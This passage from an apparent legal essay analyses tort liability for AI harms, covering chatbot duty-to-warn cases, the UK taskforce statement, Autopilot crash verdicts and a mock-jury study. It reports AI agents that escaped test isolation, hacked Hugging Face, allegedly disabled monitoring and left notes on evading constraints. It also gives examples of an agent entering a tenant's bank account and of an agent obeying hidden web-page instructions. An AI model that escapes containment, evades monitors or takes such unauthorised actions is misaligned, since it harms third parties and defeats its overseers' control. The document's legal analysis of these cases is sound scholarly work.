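Joshi's argument that somebody should have raised the alarm resembles the reasoning in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim.

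Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn about dangerous patients, 17 that permit them to, and four that do neither. She argues for a narrow version of this duty for AI companies, and her best example is OpenAI's handling of a user in British Columbia. Automated classifiers flagged the user's conversations, and people reviewed them. OpenAI suspended the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, its threshold for reporting. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in which nine people died, including the user.

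The comparison is strongest there because people at the company had read the warning signs. Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit filed in March 2026 by the father of a man who took his own life. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that no one restricted it. Whether a person ever looked at those flags would matter a great deal. Under *Tarasoff*, it is enough that a therapist should have recognised the danger, but a therapist has at least met the patient.

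Lior acknowledges several other differences. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and there is little reason to expect a company's moderators to do better. Poddar named his intended victim, but many users who write about violence name nobody, so it is unclear whom the company should warn. When the danger is to the user, the company may not know of a relative to contact, so Lior suggests letting users designate an emergency contact.

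Scale causes the greatest practical difficulty. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only roughly one flagged user in 1,100 will be planning an attack. Reporting every flagged user to the police would expose many innocent people to investigation and make the useful reports hard to find. Human review can reduce the number of false alarms, but the reviewers then have to make the predictions that therapists find hard.

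Lior points out that therapists owe their patients confidentiality while technology companies usually owe users much less, which makes disclosure by companies easier to justify. But a broad duty could push companies into surveillance, or tempt them to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything that triggers the duty. She expects courts to reject that kind of wilful blindness.

The court in *Tarasoff* needed a special relationship before it could require Poddar's therapists to act, because they had not created the danger. Joshi and the Soelberg estate, by contrast, allege that ChatGPT itself contributed to the violence. If they can prove it, they can rely on the ordinary duty not to create unreasonable risks, as Garcia did, and may not need *Tarasoff*. The therapist's duty matters most when a chatbot gave no help or encouragement and the company only learned what a user intended.

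### Foreseeing outputs or foreseeing conditions

Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) gives a more systematic reason for describing AI harms in general terms. It draws on system safety, an approach that looks for the conditions that make accidents likely instead of a single faulty part. The paper treats an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions, including what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how the companies involved are organised. A court would then ask which of those conditions each company could have foreseen and what care it could have taken.

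In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser applies the theory to companion chatbots. He accepts that nobody directly foresees or controls an AI system's outputs, and that investigators often cannot trace an accident to a single technical cause. But companies marketed some companion apps to people with mental health problems, made them available to children, and let users choose abusive personas. Computer scientists have also known since the 1960s that people attribute personality and feelings to even very simple conversational programs. Fraser argues that, given these facts, emotional dependence and encouragement to self-harm are not hard to foresee.

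The theory fits *Garcia* well, because most of the alleged design defects are conditions of this sort. It also explains why different companies may foresee different things. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has built a companion app for lonely teenagers, but the customer does. The main danger is hindsight, because almost any set of circumstances can look like an obvious hazard after an accident. A court should therefore ask whether people in the industry had recognised the combination as dangerous beforehand. The warnings inside Google are good evidence of such recognition.

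Mukherjee and Chang think adaptive agents undermine foreseeability more fundamentally. On their account, tort law can allocate responsibility if either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the system's uses and harms. A person who has ChatGPT draft a contract can revise it before signing, and the maker of a narrow diagnostic tool can anticipate how doctors will use it. An agent that adapts to its user weakens both the user's control and the developer's foresight. Their example is a contract-drafting system that gradually takes on other tasks, such as financial forecasting, until it no longer has a fixed intended use. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* likewise argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, which leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law.

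The contract example is less troubling than it seems, because a developer that sells a flexible agent can expect customers to find new uses for it and can usually learn what those uses are from its own records. If many customers are asking for forecasts, bad financial advice is a foreseeable kind of harm even though the developer never intended the agent to give financial advice. The developer could also restrict the agent to contracts. Mukherjee and Chang are more persuasive about the user, who may be unable to recognise a security flaw in code that an agent wrote, yet could face a claim when somebody exploits it.

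The proposed remedies also differ. *Bridging the Gap* would base liability on why the AI system failed and require developers to track the provenance of their workflows. Such records would be useful evidence, but if Fraser is right that investigators often cannot isolate a technical cause, many claimants would be unable to prove why the system failed. Mukherjee and Chang would replace the inquiry into causation with strict or no-fault liability for businesses in particular sectors. That would help people who get no compensation under negligence law because no reasonable developer could have anticipated how they were injured. It is a reasonable policy for such cases, but a company that gives children an app with romantic characters should expect some of them to become attached to the characters, whether or not liability is strict.

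## AI agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent can take actions that nobody asked for, whereas a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is still answering its user's question. Suppose a letting agency tells an AI agent to collect overdue rent and gives it access to the agency's email. The agent finds a tenant's banking password in an old message, logs in to the tenant's account and pays the arrears. The agency never told it to enter anyone's bank account, and the developer did not know about the tenant.

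The developer can argue that the login was an intervening cause. Courts often decline to hold a careless person liable when someone else freely chose to exploit the carelessness, and an agent that picks its own steps seems closer to a person making a choice than to a machine breaking down. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, considered a version of this argument in a consultation response to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. It warned that injured people would face a "justice gap" if an AI system's learning broke the chain of causation between the developer's decisions and the output.

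The tenant can reply that the login was the risk the developer had to guard against. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator left his customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The decorator was liable for the theft because he should have locked the door to keep thieves out. Similarly, if a careful developer would stop its agents from using passwords they come across, a developer that took no such precaution can't use its agent's login as an excuse.

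The tenant has the better argument if the developer should have anticipated this kind of act. How likely that is depends partly on how specifically the court describes the act.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The taskforce published the final version of its Legal Statement on liability for AI harms, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on 7 July 2026. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it leaves out intellectual property, data protection, public authorities' use of AI and the formation of contracts by AI systems, so it does not address the problem in *Quoine*.

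The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists three features behind that definition: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over outputs. Unpredictability makes harm harder to foresee, and opacity makes its cause harder to prove. The third feature concerns only the user's control, so the definition leaves open how much control a developer has.

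The taskforce kept the position from its draft that AI has no legal personality, so liability must be based on what people and companies did. It expects contracts to govern most disputes between businesses that supply and use AI, and negligence law to govern most others.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received. By "unless", the drafters were probably predicting how cases would be decided rather than requiring defendants to prove that an act was unforeseeable, since claimants in negligence ordinarily have to prove foreseeability.

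The law firm Pinsent Masons concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. More autonomy does give a developer more reason to supervise, but it may also weaken the case for liability, because the system may act in ways that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledged that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further.

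The barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the drafters compare an autonomous AI system to a child. A child's act does not usually break the chain of causation, even if it is deliberate. An adult who leaves matches within a six-year-old's reach cannot escape liability for the fire by pointing out that the child chose to strike one. The comparison supports the tenant, although adults know far more about what six-year-olds do with matches than developers know about what a new agent will do with a password.

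The taskforce, however, considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of an AI system unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for either to be liable.

Like the draft, the final statement does not bind any court. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the taskforce, and Whittaker, who was in the expert group that advised the drafters, writes that courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The Law Gazette reports that the drafters of this statement found no sign that anyone had yet applied negligence law to an AI failure. Their two rules are therefore predictions about what English judges will do.

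### Why autonomous acts and misuse point opposite ways

The two rules at first seem the wrong way round, because an agent's act that resembles a human decision would be expected to break the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision does. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain.

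A court can hold a criminal responsible for an act that breaks the chain of causation, but if an AI agent's act broke the chain, there might be nobody left to sue. This explains why judges would be reluctant to accept a developer's argument that its agent broke the chain, but it is a weak reason on its own to reject that argument, because being the only available defendant does not make a company careless.

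The difference in control is a better justification. A developer trains its agents, chooses their tools and can test how they behave when a task becomes difficult, but it cannot train its customers. Control also explains the exception for preventable misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, whereas a knife manufacturer has no control over a knife it has sold. A&O Shearman also doubts the comparison with knives, but its reason is that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm.

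English law has a loose precedent for obviously dangerous AI systems. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal held it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care because it had created a source of danger by selling a ship for scrap, knowing that the ship would probably go to a yard in Bangladesh with dangerous working practices. A developer that released a model known to be capable of serious harm, without suitable safeguards, might be in a similar position, but the taskforce expects such cases to be rare.

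Some acts fit both rules. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a web page, and a shopping agent reads the page and sends the fraudster money. The developer will call this misuse by a bad actor, while the customer, who asked only for a pair of shoes, will call it an autonomous act. Both rules lead to liability if developers know that agents sometimes obey hidden instructions and could make an agent ask before it pays a new recipient, because the misuse was then preventable.

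### Duties that a company cannot delegate

The taskforce's final statement added an analysis of non-delegable duties, which a company or public body still owes after handing the work to somebody else. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. In the taskforce's example, an NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals in England, buys a diagnostic tool that harms a patient. The Trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. According to A&O Shearman, the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

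A hospital's non-delegable duty gives patients some of the protection that vicarious liability gives them when human staff are at fault. The patient does not have to find out whether the hospital chose or supervised the tool carelessly. The outcome is less certain if the developer was careful too. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as making the party that delegated the work liable for the *negligence* of the party that took it over. If nobody was negligent and the tool failed in a way that no one could have anticipated, a court would have to extend that rule or leave the patient without compensation.

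Most people harmed by an agent's unrequested act are not owed a non-delegable duty. The letting agency's tenant would have to prove negligence, because Britain's strict liability for defective products does not cover pure software. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged at the launch that consultees had asked about this gap in liability, which arises when an agent causes harm even though the decision to deploy it was reasonable.

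Causation may be easier to prove than the opacity of these systems suggests. If a developer failed to keep records it should have kept, a court may judge the claimant's evidence generously. The taskforce also suggests experiments. An expert could rerun the rent task 1,000 times with the agent as sold, and 1,000 times after adding a rule against using passwords the agent finds. If the agent entered a tenant's account 40 times without the rule and once with it, the rule would probably have prevented the harm, even though nobody could explain why the agent did it.

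### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The agents acted only partly outside their instructions. OpenAI says the test prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, so it had asked for this kind of act, but not against this target. OpenAI was also the developer, deployer and user, so it had no customer or criminal to blame. It could argue that there was an intervening cause only by pointing to the agents themselves, and California's AB 316 rules out that argument.

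The first official response came on 3 August, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve documents about the intrusion, any earlier unauthorized access by its models, and employees' concerns or recommendations about safeguards. They warned that courts could penalise it for failing to do so if litigation followed. They also asked it to stop all such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter is a demand, not a court order, and most of its factual claims come from press reports.

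In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird said that OpenAI had badly managed a security test and that "The AI weaponized itself". The second remark is closer to a defence of OpenAI than an accusation, because the company's management of the test would matter less if the AI system had done this by itself.

Litigation began on 29 September, when a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court. Its complaint states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit meritless. Attributing the agents' conduct to OpenAI should be the easier part of the claim, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test and a court that follows the reasoning in the chatbot cases would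 not treat them as a third party.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to declare the company's practices a public nuisance, order it to change them and take away any profits they generated. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as a factory polluting a river. The claim suits the facts better than negligence in one respect, because the state does not have to show that a particular person suffered a loss. But courts developed nuisance law mainly for things like smoke, noise and blocked roads, so Bonta will have to persuade a judge that it also covers risky software tests.

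Hugging Face is the obvious claimant in negligence, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A negligence claim might also be difficult because American law rarely imposes a duty to avoid purely financial harm, and most of the company's loss may be the cost of investigation and repair.

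The nonprofit's suit and California's are both at an early stage.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards for such experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

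Those earlier escapes will be California's best evidence if it can prove them. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) puts the alleged total at more than 80, but only escapes before the July intrusion count towards foreseeability. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, but that report came too late to show that the intrusion was foreseeable.

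The 15 attorneys general point to other warnings. Their letter quotes press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that someone or something had disconnected the monitoring systems in earlier tests. Axios reports that OpenAI described a separate incident the day before it disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had paused an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub.

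Published evaluations had given some warning nearly two years earlier. In September 2024, OpenAI described in its o1 safety report a hacking exercise in which the target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model exploited a weakness in the surrounding test system to get the answer anyway. It did not reach the internet or another company. Still, a developer that had published this account could hardly say in 2026 that it had never considered whether an agent given a hacking task might attack something other than its assigned target.

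The accusers disagree about what OpenAI knew. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI was unaware of the escape until Hugging Face detected the intrusion. The nonprofit alleges in its suit that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Both could be right if the company knew that its agents tended to misbehave but did not notice this intrusion. Knowing about the tendency would be enough for negligence, and failing to notice hundreds of agents at work for two and a half days would itself suggest poor supervision.

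OpenAI publicly replied that Bonta had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may help the company on the standard of care, since a court will compare its precautions with those of other careful developers. But it is also close to an admission that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI says the whole industry had identified it.

The evidence therefore suggests that by July 2026 a reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of event, though perhaps not its scale. That alone would not make OpenAI liable, because a court would still have to decide what isolation and monitoring a careful company would have used.

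A first incident makes the next one more foreseeable because it changes what a reasonable developer should believe about the risk. Suppose an engineer thinks it 90 per cent likely that containment fails only once in a million test runs, and 10 per cent likely that it fails once in 10,000. Then an agent escapes during the first 10,000 runs. The chance of at least one escape in that many runs was about 63 per cent under the pessimistic estimate and about 1 per cent under the optimistic one. The engineer should now think the pessimistic estimate about 88 per cent likely to be correct, so continuing to test as before means taking a risk that now looks probable.

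The incident should change other laboratories' estimates too. It is less relevant to a retailer whose customer service agent wrongly cancels an order, because that agent was not given a hacking task and probably has its ordinary safeguards in place.

### Agents that enter websites for their users

An agent can also do exactly what its user asked and still enter a website against the owner's wishes. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in federal court in California in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity maintained that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permission and needs no one else's.

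Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorization, which the federal anti-hacking statute required. An appeal court had reached a similar result in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where users had let another company into their accounts after Facebook told it to keep out. A preliminary injunction rests on what the claimant will probably prove. The appeal court temporarily suspended this one later in March while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer pause.

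The agent's autonomy played little part in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity knew that its agent was entering Amazon's site and chose to continue after Amazon objected, so Amazon did not have to show that anyone should have foreseen the access. The same statute requires intentional access, so it is harder to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI intended its agents to hack, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company intended them to hack Hugging Face.

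## Control shared between a person and a machine

Lawsuits over AI agents are at an early stage, but juries have decided a few cases about cars that partly drive themselves. In these cases, the company that built the software and the person at the wheel could each have prevented the crash, usually at different times.

Engineers classify driving automation by level. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, the most advanced kind of driver assistance. It steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to act at any moment. In theory, a Level 2 driver is therefore always in control. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human backup in the conditions its maker designed it for.

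### Why supervision often fails

Supervising a Level 2 car is hardest when the software works well. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 miles, someone who drives 40 miles a day will go about four months between mistakes. After so many uneventful trips, most people stop watching closely. Robert Sumwalt, former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, acknowledged that operators can become complacent because a highly automated system seems so reliable.

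People also need time to work out what is happening. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but at 70 miles per hour a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that AI systems in the physical world can do immediate physical damage. A rule that depends on human supervision, such as the EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems, protects people only if the supervisor has enough time and attention to intervene.

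### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom, of the federal trial court for southern Florida, set out the facts of *Benavides v. Tesla* in a pretrial order, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Its cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

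The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert. The car covered about 46 metres in that time, roughly the distance it would have needed to stop if McGee had braked hard at once, so the alert came too late to be much use. However, McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave an attentive driver about 11 seconds to respond.

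### Each side's account of who was in control

Benavides's family and Angulo sued McGee separately and settled with him. Their case against Tesla went to trial on two claims, defective design and failure to warn. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Bloom had already thrown out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

Tesla maintained that McGee alone controlled the car. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that he had overridden the cruise control and that no car then on sale would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. McGee had acknowledged that watching for stop signs was his job whether or not Autopilot was on. No one disputed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

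Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the claimants' lawyer acknowledged McGee's negligence but argued that Tesla had let drivers behave recklessly. This argument concerned what Tesla could have done earlier. The owner's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. The claimants' experts testified that General Motors already prevented drivers from using its rival system, Super Cruise, on unsuitable roads.

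Tesla also had information about this driver. In the three months that McGee owned the car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts", which occur when a driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

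The two accounts are compatible because McGee controlled the car in the final seconds, while Tesla controlled the conditions under which he could use Autopilot. Tesla's argument about the accelerator is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked by itself, but a weaker one to the claim about strikeouts, since a longer suspension would have taken effect before McGee dropped his phone.

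### Blaming the driver and the design

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Both could be at fault because McGee's carelessness did not determine whether Tesla had designed Autopilot acceptably. Driver inattention is the danger that a monitoring system is supposed to reduce, so an inattentive driver, like the thief in *Stansbie v Troman*, is hardly an unforeseeable intervening cause. Judge Bloom had explained before the trial that an injury may have several proximate causes and that a defendant's conduct need not be the main one.

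Causation was the weakest part of the claimants' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have gotten McGee suspended from Autopilot on the day of the crash. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. That supports the theory that he relied on Autopilot too much, but he also had an obvious reason to want Tesla to share the blame. Judge Bloom held that the claimants had enough evidence for a jury to decide causation, and that they did not have to rule out every other possible cause.

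The jury's reasons can only be inferred. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that jurors accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and poor monitoring. Jurors also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla argues that this evidence was unfair because the judge had already rejected the allegation that the company withheld or destroyed data in bad faith. If the data evidence swayed the jury, the verdict is a less reliable guide to what jurors think of shared control.

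Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander. This matters because a driver's own carelessness counts against him when he sues over his injuries, but Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

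How far the driver overrode the system matters too. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 per cent of the way down, and the parties agreed that Autopilot stayed partly engaged until just before the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas who crashed into a house and killed a woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the pedal all the way down. A claimant would find it harder to blame the software for that crash than for McGee's.

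### The damages and the appeal

Hoodline (2026) puts the compensatory damages, which cover the claimants' losses, at $129 million. Tesla owes only its 33 per cent share. The jury added punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, against Tesla alone.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's losses | $70 million | $23.1 million |
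| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

McGee's share of the compensatory damages is about $86 million. Tesla does not have to cover it, regardless of how much McGee paid in his settlement. Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla therefore saved Tesla $1.29 million.

The split may also affect the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages after the reduction for McGee's fault. The cap would then be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. If a court used the full compensatory damages of $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not lower the punitive damages. Tesla mainly argues that it should pay no punitive damages, because a Florida appeal court rejected them in *Tesla v. Banner*, which it considers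 materially identical.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the features the claimants wanted were not standard in 2019, and that cars which brake for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other collisions. This second argument is a good objection to the braking theory, but it does not apply to restricting where drivers can use Autopilot. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

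In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending, so the verdict stands for now.

Tesla reportedly turned down an offer to settle the case for $60 million before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It has since settled other cases before they reached a jury, including one over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had allowed a claim that Tesla misled customers about Autopilot to proceed. The terms are confidential, so the settlement does not show who was in control.

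### The Uber test car and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors rather than jurors divided the blame for the best-known death involving a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary, but her phone was streaming a television show and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

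The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, which was enough time to stop. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, programmed a one-second delay before its software could brake hard, and cut its test crews from two people to one.

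The board nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The board's findings do not determine legal liability.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

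The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a moral crumple zone. The human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

The Uber case fits the description fairly well, because Uber's decisions had made Vasquez's attention almost the only safeguard. That does not make her blameless, since watching the road was her job and nothing prevented her from doing it. She was convicted and Uber was not prosecuted, but this does not show that a civil jury would have cleared the company. Criminal cases require stronger proof, and an individual's conduct is often easier to prosecute than a series of engineering decisions.

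*Benavides* is a less convincing example. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, the driver, but he had 11 seconds in which he could have stopped, and the jury held Tesla responsible for the rest.

### Where jurors move an AI system's share of the blame

In an experiment from November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when people want to blame an AI system but cannot. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each read two of four scenarios about generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

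Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. They did so more often in the manuscript and data scenarios, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm. How much a participant thought of everyday AI systems as having minds made little difference.

Three participants started with the same answer about the manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. They redistributed the AI system's share differently. The last two columns show what each answer would mean for a victim who lost $100,000 if the user had no money.

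| New split (victim / deployer / user) | Victim gets if the deployer pays only its share | Victim gets if the deployer must also cover the user's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share proportionally, apart from rounding. The third reduced the deployer's share and blamed the victim and user more.

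Whether the second participant shifted blame unfairly depends on the starting assumption. If the deployer should answer for everything its system does, any increase in the victim's or user's share counts as what the study calls leakage. Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent) on that assumption, but in only 26 of 95 (27 per cent) when they treated proportional increases as acceptable. The lower figure is better evidence of bias against victims and users, because American courts commonly use proportional increases when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. The higher figure assumes that the deployer ought to bear the AI system's whole share, which is the question in dispute.

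Even the lower figure may be too high. No comparison group answered the question twice without learning that the AI system could not bear fault, and some people might have changed their numbers anyway. The participants also worked from short written descriptions, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, and none of the scenarios involved driving. Earlier research on cars is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

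Participants' views about control predicted how they assigned fault. Before assigning it, they answered questions about whether each party was obliged to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. In the second round, when two parties had both caused harm unintentionally but participants thought more of these conditions applied to one of them, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced this result in about 58 per cent. This supports the claimants' strategy in *Benavides* of showing the jury how much Tesla could have done before the last five seconds.

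Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect the whole award, minus the victim's own share of fault, from any one of them. A similar rule in *Benavides* would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million, leaving it to seek about $86 million from McGee. The proposal would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, as the last column of the table shows, but not when they shift it to the victim. In the few American states that still bar any claim by a victim who was even slightly at fault, all three victims in the table would get nothing.

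Jurors might also be tempted to find a wealthy company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. The experiment tested this in a third round, where participants learned the liability rules and saw what their percentages meant in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave essentially the same reasons as before. People may behave differently, though, when a real, badly injured claimant is in the courtroom.

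### Deciding who is responsible before a crash

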